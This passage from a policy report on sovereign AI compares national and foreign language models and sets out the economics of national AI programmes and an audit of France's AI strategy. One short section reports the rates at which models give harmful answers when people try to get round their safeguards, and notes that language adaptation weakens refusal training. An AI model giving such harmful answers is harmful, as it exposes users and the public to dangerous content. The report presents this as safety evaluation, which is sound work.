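| GPT-5.4 | United States | No | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | Yes | 73% |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | Yes | 30% |
| Solar Open | South Korea | Yes | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | Yes | 18% |
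| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | Yes | 11% |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | Yes | 7% |

K-EXAONE beat the French model and Meta's, so its Korean training may well have helped. But going by this test, Qwen would have been a much better choice for a Korean ministry that wanted to run a model on its own machines, leaving aside any worry about Chinese influence on Qwen's political answers.

The test may favour the leading American models, since Choi and colleagues used some of them to find the taboos and write the scenarios. Native speakers chose the final versions, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The test also counts only what a model mentions, so it can miss taboos that the model would identify if asked more directly. The ten global models identified 83% of the problems when asked more directly, against 50% in the longer scenarios. The researchers did not report the same comparison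 for local models.

Europe has a similar gap between commercial and open-weight models. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play multi-turn conversational games in 30 languages. Both commercial systems beat every open-weight model in all 24 official EU languages. Two Chinese models did better in Chinese than in any other language, but an American commercial system had the highest score in Chinese. Companies can thus make a model unusually good in their own language without making it the best one available for speakers of that language.

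The best model overall is not always the best for a particular country. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average across 91 languages, but another model beat it in 36 of them. Governments should test models in their own language before choosing one. But the rankings were similar across languages, so the winner in a given language will often be another leading foreign model.

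Korean models look better on general tests. In August 2026, Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and fourth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Edaily. The index covers tasks such as finance, coding and science. The ranking is therefore evidence that a Korean start-up can build a competitive model, but not that the model handles questions about Korea better. The strongest evidence of a local advantage is still Solar Open 2's result on Korean office work, but its developer, Upstage, designed that test.

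### Are national models safe?

Chae and colleagues also measured how often models gave harmful answers when someone tried to get around their safeguards. Llama 3 8B did so in 15.6% of attempts, compared with between 32.2% and 73.6% for models from smaller companies that mainly serve their home markets.

The Thai and Norwegian models are the most informative cases, because they started from Llama 3 8B and gave harmful answers two to three times as often as it did. Training a model on new material changes the same parameters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A developer who adapts a model to a new language therefore has to recheck its safeguards and may need to repeat part of the safety training. Chae and colleagues tested the models with only one method, so other methods could give a different ranking.

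The newer tests by Choi and colleagues also showed a gap, but a less consistent one. The 27 local models gave unsafe answers in about 62% of cases on average, compared with about 46% for the ten global models for the same nine countries. Rates among the global models ranged from 3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 99% for Mistral Large 3. On the Korean questions, K-EXAONE's rate of 46% was almost the same as GPT-5.4's. A model's safety seems to depend more on its developer's safety work than on the developer's nationality.

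A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading, since it may reflect a model's failure to give useful answers. The small French model CroissantLLM gave unsafe answers only 8% of the time, often because its replies were unusable, with 63% of them irrelevant or incoherent. India's Sarvam-105B is a better example of a safe local model, since it properly refused 64% of the requests and rarely gave an irrelevant reply, but it still gave unsafe answers to about a third of the requests. A government that buys a national model should therefore ask for the share of proper refusals as well as the share of harmful answers.

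Developers can also add separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops SEA-LION, released a set of these for Southeast Asia in 2026, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*.

### When does local training help?

Local training should help most when the base model was trained on very little text in the language. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, the base model for one version of SEA-LION, on 36 trillion tokens. The adapted version was trained on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% of the original amount.

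If ten languages shared the addition equally, each would get 10 billion tokens. A language that made up 0.01% of the original text would go from 3.6 billion tokens to 13.6 billion, almost four times as much. One that made up 1% would go from 360 billion to 370 billion, a gain of less than 3%. The same programme could therefore do a lot for Burmese or Lao but almost nothing for a language that is already common online. This may be why Typhoon's fluency in Thai improved so much.

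National models may also have an advantage in tokenisation. Hakimov and colleagues found that running a model in the median non-English language cost 31% more than in English, and inefficient tokenisers are a likely reason. A developer who trains a model from scratch can design a better tokeniser. Developers who adapt a foreign model often keep its tokeniser, as AI Singapore did in *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, and so keep the costs that come with it.

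Local law is a weaker reason to train a national model than it may seem. Laws are written down, so they are often already in large models' training data. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the global models detected 56% of the legal problems but only 32% of the problems with symbolic taboos, such as unlucky numbers and gifts. Laws also change, and giving a model the current text with each question is usually easier than retraining it. Local data on unwritten customs is more promising, although the local models have not yet benefited much from it.

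Dialects may be the best case for local training, because they have little text and attract little commercial interest, but the major comparisons barely cover them. Results can also differ between countries that share a language. *INCLUDE-2.0* found that the benefit of asking questions in Spanish rather than English varied among Spanish-speaking countries.

A foreign model may also contain more knowledge about a country than its English answers show. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models, including some adapted for Greek, Polish and Persian. The models were generally more capable in English, but they had better access to local cultural knowledge in the local language. Improving a model's general skills in the local language can therefore bring out knowledge it already has, whoever built it.

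Scale matters more for reasoning, mathematics and coding, because a model can learn these skills in one language and use them in another. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Korean AI Models Asked to Solve CSAT Math Problems* that researchers at Sogang University tested models on South Korea's university entrance exam in mathematics. Most models from the national competition's teams scored in the 20s and the best of them scored 58, well behind foreign models.

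Larger models also handle culture better. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, local models with fewer than 10 billion parameters detected 1% of the problems on average, while those with more than 50 billion detected 14%. A small country that can afford only a small model may therefore get more from adapting a large foreign model than from building its own from scratch.

### Apertus and SEA-LION

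Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus from scratch with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also published the training data and code. Singapore's SEA-LION team instead adapts other developers' models and switches to better ones when they appear.

#### Confidential translation in Ticino

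The Swiss canton of Ticino often has to translate documents about migrants and private matters. Its staff are allowed to use the online translator DeepL, but they must remove any sensitive details by hand. To avoid this, the canton commissioned a translation tool that runs in its own data centre. Artificialy, a local company, adapted the smaller version of Apertus for the job.

EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports the results of the company's own translation test. Apertus 8B scored 90% before extra training and 94% after it, against 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. CNAS cites this as an example of a national model good enough for a particular job. The comparison is weaker evidence about Apertus itself, because EPFL gives no score for Llama with the same extra training. Before that training, Apertus 8B was slightly behind Llama and the larger Apertus model was slightly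 ahead.

The canton could already keep its documents private without a Swiss model, because the earlier version of its tool used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Apertus gave officials full information about its training data, which they wanted for ethical reasons. It also works well in Swiss languages, since about 40% of its training data is not in English.

Apertus is less suitable for harder tasks. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that version 1.5, from July 2026, still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. The Zurich agency Liip has run Apertus in a public assistant that answers questions about the city, but it had not used the model for any client. Its main concern was that answers did not always stick to the sources. But some mistakes came from the surrounding software, which once failed to find the latest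 figure for Zurich's population.

Openness also leaves the developers with less training data, because they avoid data that they cannot legally publish. An engineer at Artificialy estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. The team is not trying to catch up. Its leader, Imanol Schlag, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the purpose is to provide trustworthy AI that other organisations can build on.

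#### Changing base models in Singapore

SEA-LION is part of a S$70 million programme that also funds a second family of models. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, has said that SEA-LION does not compete with frontier models (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). The team has used Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus as base models.

This approach gets good results from small models. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that a version based on Gemma 3 came first in Tamil and Filipino and fourth of 55 models overall on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages. The model can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. According to TechNode, the Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM itself, so an independent test would be more convincing, but these results suggest that adapting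 a strong base model can work.

Singapore benefits from each new foreign model without paying for most of its training. It depends on foreign companies to keep releasing models, but no single company can stop the project because it uses a range of base models. Switzerland can keep improving Apertus even if every foreign company stops releasing models, but Swiss users who choose Apertus now get a weaker model for most difficult work.

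### Who uses national models?

Apertus is in use, but its known uses are small. It had over four million downloads in its first year, according to Swissinfo, but one person or automated system can download a model many times, so this is not a count of users. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. Ticino planned to begin with about 100 employees, and the Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to prepare its newsletter and search transcripts of the cantonal parliament.

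Individual SEA-LION models show far fewer downloads than Apertus's total. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page on Hugging Face showed about 2,900 downloads for the most popular model listed, 1,300 for the larger Qwen version and 300 for the Apertus version. These figures are not directly comparable with Apertus's total because Hugging Face's counters normally cover only the past month and exclude copies from other sites. They also exclude people who use a product built on SEA-LION without knowing it.

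Korean models have been available for years, but 91% of AI app users in South Korea still use ChatGPT. Some of them may also use Korean products.

The government hopes to attract more of them with a public assistant called AI for Everyone, due on 15 December. Officials say it reaches 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. Eastmoney's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能 实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* (2026), citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reports that the participating companies' models trail leading foreign ones by up to 58 points on the Artificial Analysis index. An assistant with good search and other tools can do better than its underlying model, so the official claim could still be true. How many people keep using the service after trying it will be better evidence of its value than either number.

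## What economic models predict about costs and gains

Few sovereign AI programmes have run long enough to show whether they pay for themselves, so most published figures on their economics are forecasts. Economists usually start from an estimate of how much AI could raise productivity, then assume that a policy speeds up or slows AI adoption.

BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* describes a common recipe, which the consultancy used for the United Kingdom. For each sector, BCG multiplies three numbers:

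productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

Suppose AI makes workers 25% more productive at the tasks it can help with, those tasks make up 40% of all tasks, and the share of firms using AI rises by 30 percentage points over ten years. Productivity then rises by 3%. If a policy delays the start of adoption by four years and adoption then grows at the same speed, the share of firms using AI rises by only 18 points over the ten years, and productivity by 1.8%. This loss follows arithmetically from the length of the delay, which the forecaster chose.

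The other inputs are also uncertain. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, reports estimates of AI's effect on productivity over a decade that range from below 1% to 35%. A delay that removes two-fifths of the gain would therefore lower it by less than 0.4 percentage points on the lowest estimate and by 14 percentage points on the highest.

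### Oxford Economics on Asia-Pacific

Oxford Economics' *The economics of sovereign AI* (2026) compares five policies for Asia-Pacific countries, from open to restrictive. At the open end, foreign cloud companies can serve almost everyone, and only a few highly sensitive uses must keep their data in the country. Oxford Economics calls this kind of approach "assurance-led" because the government checks how suppliers behave rather than restricting who owns them. At the restrictive end, the government requires a domestically owned AI stack.

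The AI Adoption Initiative commissioned the report. Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions* describes the initiative as a global community of AI policy experts. Oxford Economics does not name the initiative's funders on the report's official page. Their identity matters because large foreign cloud companies would gain from the open policies the report favours. One of the report's economists, Anubhav Mohanty, has worked for Amazon and Meta as well as British government departments.

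Oxford Economics makes the estimate in four steps, according to its method appendix. It first divides the world's 2024 stock of AI compute among countries by GDP and the share of firms that use AI, and projects each country's needs forward. It then estimates the cost of meeting those needs at home, including data centres, software and training for developers. Next, it estimates how much restrictions slow AI adoption, using indices of digital openness and limits on foreign ownership, plus the time needed to build infrastructure. Finally, it converts slower adoption into lost productivity and GDP.

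Mohanty estimates in *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back* that the most restrictive policy would cost Japan an extra $149.7 billion between 2025 and 2035, or about 0.3% of its GDP over the period. India would pay $102.5 billion (0.2%) and Singapore $29.1 billion (0.4%). Higher prices and less choice would delay firms' adoption of AI by three to five years and keep it lower afterwards. Mohanty puts the resulting loss of GDP by 2035 at $58.2 billion for Japan and $54.7 billion for India.

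Henry Worthington, a managing director at Oxford Economics, told Computer Weekly that delayed adoption probably accounts for most of the GDP loss under restrictive policies. This can be true even though, in the published figures, Japan's direct cost is more than twice its loss from slower adoption, because a direct cost is not the same as lost GDP. Building a data centre counts as economic activity, and some of the money becomes Japanese wages, although the part that buys American chips does not. Adding the two figures gives only a rough total, because Mohanty compares direct costs with the assurance-led policy and the GDP loss with unrestricted adoption.

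Computer Weekly describes Japan's $58.2 billion loss as cumulative. If so, it is about 0.1% of the country's output over the period, which is small for a delay of three to five years. If the figure were instead the loss in 2035 alone, it would be roughly 1% of that year's output.

The larger problem is that few governments are attempting the most restrictive policy. Japan subsidises domestic cloud companies but lets them buy Nvidia chips, and Worthington praises its approach. His example of a costly policy is South Korea's security certification scheme for cloud services, which long kept foreign providers out of most public-sector work. That scheme restricts who may sell cloud services and is not a programme to build models or buy GPUs. Worthington also says the study is not an argument against domestic investment in AI. The results are therefore evidence against excluding foreign suppliers,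 but provide little evidence about whether South Korea should train its own model.

Oxford Economics left out China, the clearest example of a restrictive policy that produced a strong AI industry, because other countries in the region cannot match its scale. This is reasonable for a study of middle powers, but it leaves the study with no real case of how adoption changed after a country closed its market.

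### Estimates of the cost of keeping data at home

Some countries have had data-localisation rules for years, so economists have more experience to draw on. In 2021 Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that over five years a one-point rise on their index of data restrictions lowers a country's gross trade output by 7% and its productivity by 2.9%, and raises prices in industries that rely on data by 1.5%. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, used a trade model to simulate rules that seven economies had proposed or passed. It estimated losses ranging from 0.1% of GDP in India to 1.7% in Vietnam.

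Both studies predate ChatGPT. Countries that restrict data often restrict other trade too, which makes the effect of the data rules hard to isolate. A government can also fund a national data centre without restricting data.

### A formal model of sovereignty and openness

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat the choice between control and foreign technology as a planning problem. Both work for the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. In their model, a planner divides a budget among data, compute, models and "norms", meaning local languages and values. The planner also chooses how open the country should be to foreign technology and joint research, and tries to make national welfare, W, as high as possible:

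W = α × S + (1 − α) × g × ln(1 + k × O) − λ × p × O

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Sovereignty, an index from 0 to 1 |
| O | Openness, from 0 (no foreign links) to 1 (fully connected) |
| α | The weight on sovereignty, from 0 to 1; the benefits of openness get the rest |
| g, k | The size of the benefits of openness and how quickly they level off |
| p | The cost of being exposed to foreign suppliers, per unit of openness |
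| λ | How strongly the planner wants to avoid that exposure |

The sovereignty index is a weighted average of the country's capacity in the four areas. Capacity in each area is 1 − e^(−a × x), where x is spending and a is how efficiently money turns into capacity, so each additional unit of spending adds less capacity than the one before. Control over models also gets a bonus of θ × data capacity × compute capacity, where θ measures how much data and compute reinforce each other. If θ is 0.5, a country with a data capacity of 0.8 and a compute capacity of 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.04, while a country with 0.5 of each gets 0.125. Singh and Sengupta therefore advise governments to expand data and compute together.

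More openness is worthwhile until its extra benefit equals the extra cost of exposure, which gives:

best O = (1 − α) × g ÷ (λ × p) − 1 ÷ k

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the planner chooses 0 or 1 respectively. With the invented values α = 0.7, g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.35. Doubling the cost of exposure lowers it to 0.05, close to isolation, and halving the cost raises it to 0.95. Singh and Sengupta conclude that most countries should choose something between isolation and full openness, but the equations allow nearly any answer until someone measures p, g and the other inputs.

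The model also leaves out the main reason for building a fallback, which is to limit the harm if foreign suppliers cut a country off. In the model, the cost of exposure to those suppliers is the same however much capacity the country has at home. If sovereignty instead reduced that cost in proportion, from p to p × (1 − S), the best level of openness for a country with S = 0.5 would rise from 0.35 to 0.95. Domestic capacity would make it safer to use foreign AI, and the supposed trade-off between sovereignty and openness would largely disappear.

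#### India and the Gulf

Singh and Sengupta judge India relatively strong in data and compute but weak in models. They recommend adapting models for health, farming and welfare instead of pursuing a frontier model. They also recommend linking data to compute, with targets such as using more than 75% of GPU capacity. They suggest that India stay open by continuing to import chips and take part in joint research, but run AI for sensitive public services inside the country. Their assessment of Indian models is out of date because they wrote it before Sarvam presented its 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026.

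They also calculate a threshold that the sovereignty gained per unit of Indian spending has to exceed. Raising a rupee of tax costs the economy more than a rupee, because taxes discourage work and investment. A 1987 study put this cost at 1.54 to 2.17 rupees. Dividing it by an assumed α of 0.7 gives a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1. But sovereignty here is an index with a maximum of 1, and the model does not specify the unit of spending. The threshold therefore cannot be applied until someone decides what a point of sovereignty is worth in money.

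For Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Singh and Sengupta suggest targets, such as auditing 80% of high-risk systems every year, but they do not calculate a spending threshold or the best level of openness. They infer from large public investments that both governments put a high weight on sovereignty and can raise money more cheaply than India. In the model, a higher weight on sovereignty should make a country less open. Raising α from 0.7 to 0.85 in the example above cuts the best level of openness from 0.35 to 0.05. The Gulf states still rely heavily on American companies. Singh and Sengupta think this is partly because the agreement between governments that accompanies G42's partnership with Microsoft reduces the risk of exposure. In the example, such an agreement would have to halve p to bring openness back to 0.35.

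### The IMF staff's estimate of insurance value

Bellon and colleagues include the value of a domestic fallback in their model of the British economy. In the model, firms adopt AI for a task when it saves more than it costs, and AI raises the country's output by about 3.3% after five years and 8% after ten if foreign models remain available at competitive prices. The economists then add a markup to the cost of adopting foreign AI, to represent trade barriers or a supplier's market power. Firms can pay the markup, go without AI, or use a British alternative, which the economists assume is 90% as effective as foreign AI.

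| Markup on foreign AI | Productivity gain after five years without a British alternative | With a British alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53% | Not needed |
| 15% | 0.24% | 0.30% |
| 25% | 0.08% | 0.30% |
| 40% | None | 0.30% |

A 25% markup would reduce UK output by about £82 billion a year, and the alternative would recover about £40 billion of that. Bellon and colleagues compare this with the government's AI commitment of just over £2 billion and conclude that the case for investing is strong, provided the government does not try to replicate frontier models. They favour data centres, energy, varied chip supplies and subsidised compute.

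The loss is surprisingly large for a 25% markup, mostly because the model assumes that the cost of adopting AI falls slowly, in a straight line to a fifth of its starting level over 17 years. By year five, the cost is still about 76% of its starting level. A 25% markup raises it to about 96%, roughly its year-one level, and a 40% markup raises it above the starting level, so nobody adopts foreign AI. The central scenario thus amounts to a delay of about four years, similar to the one in the Oxford Economics study. Oxford Economics attributes its delay to restrictions on foreign suppliers, whereas in the IMF model the delay results from dependence on them.

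The markup also applies to the whole cost of adoption, including the work of fitting AI into a firm. If fees to foreign suppliers made up a third of that cost, they would have to rise by 75% to raise the total by 25%.

The 90% figure may be optimistic too. Bellon and colleagues call it conservative, but they also report that DeepSeek scores only about 74% as high as the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. In their economic model, using AI that is 10% less effective removes more than two-fifths of the productivity gain, so a British AI model at DeepSeek's level might recover very little. The scenarios also assume that British firms cannot choose a foreign open-weight model. If they could, some of the £40 billion would be available without a British one.

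Bellon and colleagues give no probability for the disruption. If maintaining the alternative cost £4 billion a year, it would pay for itself if the probability of disruption were 10% a year, assuming the £40 billion figure is right. But the model does not show what it would cost to build an alternative that is 90% as effective.

### Income kept at home

Domestic capacity could also keep income in the country that would otherwise go to foreign suppliers. In the IMF model, which gives some idea of how much this might matter, British output is 8% higher after ten years but productivity is only 1.4% higher. Most of the difference comes from firms investing in computing and other capital. Bellon and colleagues acknowledge that if firms buy some of this as services from abroad, the output figure overstates the UK's own gain.

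Forecasters would need to know what share of spending goes abroad with and without a national programme, because a British data centre would still buy foreign chips.

### Why a large market is not a national benefit

Consultancies publish much bigger numbers. McKinsey's *Sovereign AI* estimates that sovereignty requirements could influence 30% to 40% of AI spending, creating a market of $500 billion to $600 billion a year by 2030. A McKinsey presentation also titled *Sovereign AI* (Schaubroeck, 2026) calculates total spending as the sum of $700 billion for infrastructure, from McKinsey's own model, and $600 billion to $800 billion for applications and models, from outside market researchers. Taking 30% to 40% of this total gives about $390 billion to $600 billion, so McKinsey's published range is near the top of what these inputs support.

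"Influence" is a loose test. A hospital that buys Microsoft's cloud and asks for its data to stay in the country could count towards the sovereign market, even if it would have bought the service anyway. McKinsey's *The sovereign AI agenda* similarly predicts that up to 40% of AI workloads could move to sovereign environments. Deloitte expects governments and companies to commit, though not necessarily spend, more than $100 billion on sovereign compute in 2026 alone, according to a sponsored article in Fortune, *How sovereign AI is impacting the global enterprise landscape*. These firms advise governments and companies on AI, so they benefit if clients see a large opportunity.

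Even an accurate market forecast would measure what buyers spend, not what a country gains. Suppose a country's firms move $4 billion of computing from a foreign cloud to a local one that charges 30% more. French auditors found premiums in this range for sovereign clouds. The sovereign market grows by $5.2 billion, but the firms pay $1.2 billion more for the same service. The country gains only if the added security is worth more than that extra $1.2 billion, or if the local provider employs people and capital that would otherwise have earned much less.

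In McKinsey's *What is sovereign AI?*, the consultant Melanie Krawina estimates that sovereign AI would add about €480 billion a year to Europe's GDP by the end of the decade, or 2% to 3% of the EU's current output. The reasoning, given in McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe’s AI adoption*, is that worries about trust, security and dependence are the biggest obstacles to using AI in Europe, so addressing them would speed up adoption. Oxford Economics, by contrast, assumes that sovereignty measures slow adoption.

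Either view could be right, depending on the policy. Distrust of Microsoft delayed France's health data platform, which supports McKinsey's view, but French departments barely used the government's own clouds. An optional sovereign service can help cautious customers without harming anyone else, whereas a ban on foreign suppliers also affects firms that were happy with them.

### What would change the sign of the result?

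The best-measured inputs to these forecasts are GDP, current adoption rates and experimental results on how AI affects individual tasks. But whether the forecasts show a gain or a loss from sovereign AI depends on inputs that are mostly assumed, namely how much a policy delays or speeds up adoption, how good the domestic alternative is, and how likely the country is to lose access to foreign AI.

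Oxford Economics estimated direct costs and lost productivity, so its figures leave out the value of insurance against being cut off from American AI. Including that value could reverse the result. If both of its figures for Japan are cumulative, the most restrictive policy costs about $19 billion a year. Suppose that AI adds 5% to Japan's output, or about $225 billion a year, and that a domestic stack would preserve 60% of this gain in a year without American AI. The policy would then break even if the chance of such a year were about one in seven. If AI added only 1%, the chance would have to be about 70%.

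A country can also protect itself more cheaply by keeping open-weight models on standby, in which case a complete domestic stack adds less, as in the earlier insurance calculation. The World Bank fears that other countries would be harmed if many governments built separate stacks, but none of these forecasts includes that harm.

BCG warns that a country that builds a national stack is betting on today's approach, in which large language models need enormous computing power. If a different kind of AI replaces these models, the government could lose much of what it spent on specialised equipment, while a country that rents computing power could switch when its contract ends. But a new approach that needed far less computing power would also make it cheaper for middle powers to build good models of their own.

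## What audits and outcome data show about firms, jobs and research

More than 1,000 French start-ups worked on AI in 2025, about twice as many as in 2021. France had a national AI strategy throughout those years, but this does not prove that the strategy created the companies. After ChatGPT's release, investors around the world went looking for AI start-ups, so many of the French ones would probably have appeared anyway. A programme deserves credit only for its additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without it:

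additional start-ups = start-ups with the programme − start-ups without the programme

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a programme, so evaluators estimate it from a similar group that the programme did not reach. Suppose France went from 500 AI start-ups to 1,000, while a comparable country without a programme went from 500 to 850. If France would otherwise have grown at the same rate, its strategy added 150 start-ups, less than a third of the increase. The 850 is invented, and no country is similar enough to France to make such an estimate precise, but leaving out the comparison would mean crediting the strategy with all 500 additional start-ups.

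### France's national AI strategy

France launched its strategy in March 2018, early enough for some results to be visible. The first phase, until 2022, focused on research. The second began in earnest in 2023 and aimed to spread AI through the economy. The Cour des comptes, France's audit court, gives the most detailed account of both phases in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (November 2025).

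#### Money planned, committed and paid

A French ministry first plans an amount, then commits it by signing grants and contracts, and pays it out later, often over several years. The three figures can differ greatly:

| Part of the strategy | Planned | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2018–2022 | €1,527 million | €1,272 million | No reliable total |
| Second phase, to 30 June 2025 | €1,055 million | €830 million | €289 million |
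| – research and higher education | €688 million | €525 million | €136 million |
| – generative AI and computing power | €136 million | €109 million | €50 million |
| – embedded, efficient and trustworthy AI | €221 million | €185 million | €95 million |
| – adoption by firms | €10 million | €10 million | €7.5 million |

The government originally announced €1.5 billion of state money for the second phase, then cut the plan by about a third before spending much of it. By mid-2025 it had paid 35% of what it had committed, or 27% of the reduced plan. It first committed funds to the largest item, €360 million for nine university centres called AI Clusters, three years after first announcing it.

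Spending in the first phase also differed from the plan. Research received €588 million instead of the planned €445 million, while support for the wider economy received €114 million instead of €390 million. The €128 million planned for higher education below doctoral level was never committed. The officials in charge had great difficulty reconstructing these figures for the Cour des comptes, and nobody could produce a reliable figure for the private money that the government said it had attracted.

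#### Research and training

The auditors found the clearest success in research. The first phase paid for four interdisciplinary institutes with 150 research chairs. Inria, the national computing research institute, estimates that over four years the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers, funded almost 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. An earlier evaluation by the Cour des comptes, from 2023, had concluded that giving priority to research kept France from falling behind.

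France climbed from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. The second phase can explain little of that rise, because the AI Clusters received their first money in late 2024 and had only €61 million by the following June, too little and too late to change a country's research within months. The first phase and private companies could have contributed. A ranking also depends on how other countries perform and how its publisher weights the scores.

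The clusters are supposed to train about 101,600 people a year by 2030. Their universities already trained 39,200 in 2023, before the clusters had any money, so the clusters could be responsible for an increase of at most 62,400. Some of that increase would probably happen without them, because students everywhere want to learn about AI.

Companies contributed more to the clusters than the required 20%. In two of them, at Paris-Saclay and on the Côte d'Azur, private partners pledged more than twice as much as the state. This shows that companies value the research, but some might have paid for similar work without a public grant. Several of the partners are foreign, including Meta, Huawei and GE Healthcare. Their involvement is compatible with the aim of doing good research in France, but less so with the aim of keeping the results under French control.

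Keeping researchers is harder than funding them. The Cour des comptes found that efforts to recruit AI researchers from abroad fell short, partly because academic salaries were low and recruits got little help settling in. The clusters mostly fund temporary jobs, and private companies can offer far more than universities. France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number in the world, but that figure does not show how many would have left without the strategy.

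#### Start-ups

French AI start-ups raised almost €2 billion in 2024. At the start of 2023 only one French company was working on generative AI models, and within months there were about ten. The auditors credit the national AI coordinator with reacting quickly to ChatGPT and meeting founders, often before they had set up their companies or decided to do so in France.

Results from individual schemes were more modest. In one programme, AI companies solved problems set by large firms and public bodies, but a government evaluation found that these sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. The four research institutes proposed six start-ups, of which three were created. Inria's start-up scheme, which the strategy did not fund, supported 160 projects between 2020 and 2024 and produced more than 60 companies.

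#### Adoption by ordinary firms

The second phase was meant to spread AI through the economy, but only 1% of its budget went directly to helping firms adopt it. IA Booster, the only scheme for this purpose, offered small and medium-sized companies advice in stages. More than 20,000 people took part in its webinars and online courses, and around 700 companies paid for an individual assessment. About 120 went on to the next stage, a plan for introducing a particular AI system. The government planned a further stage, in which advisers would have helped companies test the system, but dropped it for lack of money.

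Every completed assessment identified at least one simple, inexpensive use of AI. But the companies assessed had volunteered and paid, so they were probably keener on AI than most, and a company that finds a use for AI may not profit from it. The national coordinator's office considered the results mixed and did not renew the funding.

AI use among small and very small French companies nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, though 32% had no plans to use it soon, according to *L’entreprise 5.0*, a French Senate report (Michallet and Garnier, 2026). Michallet and Garnier attribute the rise partly to ambitious French and European strategies. That is doubtful for the national scheme, whose 700 companies are only about 0.4% of the 159,000 small and medium-sized firms they think need support. Cheap chatbots that employees could try for themselves are a much more likely cause.

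#### Recommendations and the government's answer

The Cour des comptes made ten recommendations. It wanted a new general secretariat for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025, because the national coordinator had essentially one deputy and little authority over the ministries. It also wanted the government to evaluate past results thoroughly, add computing power in partnership with the EU and private companies, provide much more training, and use public contracts more to support French suppliers. The government had started the second phase without evaluating the first, and the third, in February 2025, without evaluating either.

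The AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, defended the strategy two months later, when a parliamentary committee asked whether France was spending enough. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026), she said that the state had committed €2.5 billion and could not pay for everything, so the private sector had to contribute. That figure is higher than the €2.1 billion in commitments the auditors counted up to mid-2025, and far above the amount paid. She also pointed to the €109 billion in data centre investment companies had announced at the Paris AI summit. Three-quarters of the twelve main projects had secured a site, a step that comes before construction.

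Her answer is a reasonable defence of modest public spending, but it does not show what the spending achieved. In July 2026 the member of parliament Antoine Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, asked the government for results against each numerical target. One target was to capture, by 2025, 10% to 15% of the world market for embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as cars and robots. He also said that the coordinator's post had been empty from July 2025 to March 2026, and that in June the government had announced another €655 million for AI.

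### How much did public support matter to Mistral?

Mistral is the most successful AI company to emerge in France since the strategy began. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, the largest equity round by a European technology company, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. CTech's *Mistral raises $3.5 billion at $24 billion valuation* reports that the company expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. If public support made this possible, spending a few hundred million euros on it could look like good value.

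The idea of state support predates Mistral. Fortune (2025) reports that in the summer of 2022 the entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, later an adviser to Mistral, gave the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page proposal for an AI non-profit backed by the French state. Three researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta in Paris instead founded Mistral as a private company in April 2023.

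Mistral has benefited from public money in several ways:

| Support | What happened | Would Mistral have managed without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Education and research | Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, did his doctorate at Inria | Probably not in the same form, but he began it before the 2018 strategy |
| Computing power | Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, for help with its first model | Probably, since it also rented commercial GPUs |
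| Investment | Bpifrance, the state investment bank, bought shares | Probably, since private investors supplied most of the money |
| Public contracts | French ministries are introducing Mistral's tools | Probably, though public customers may have increased its sales and credibility |

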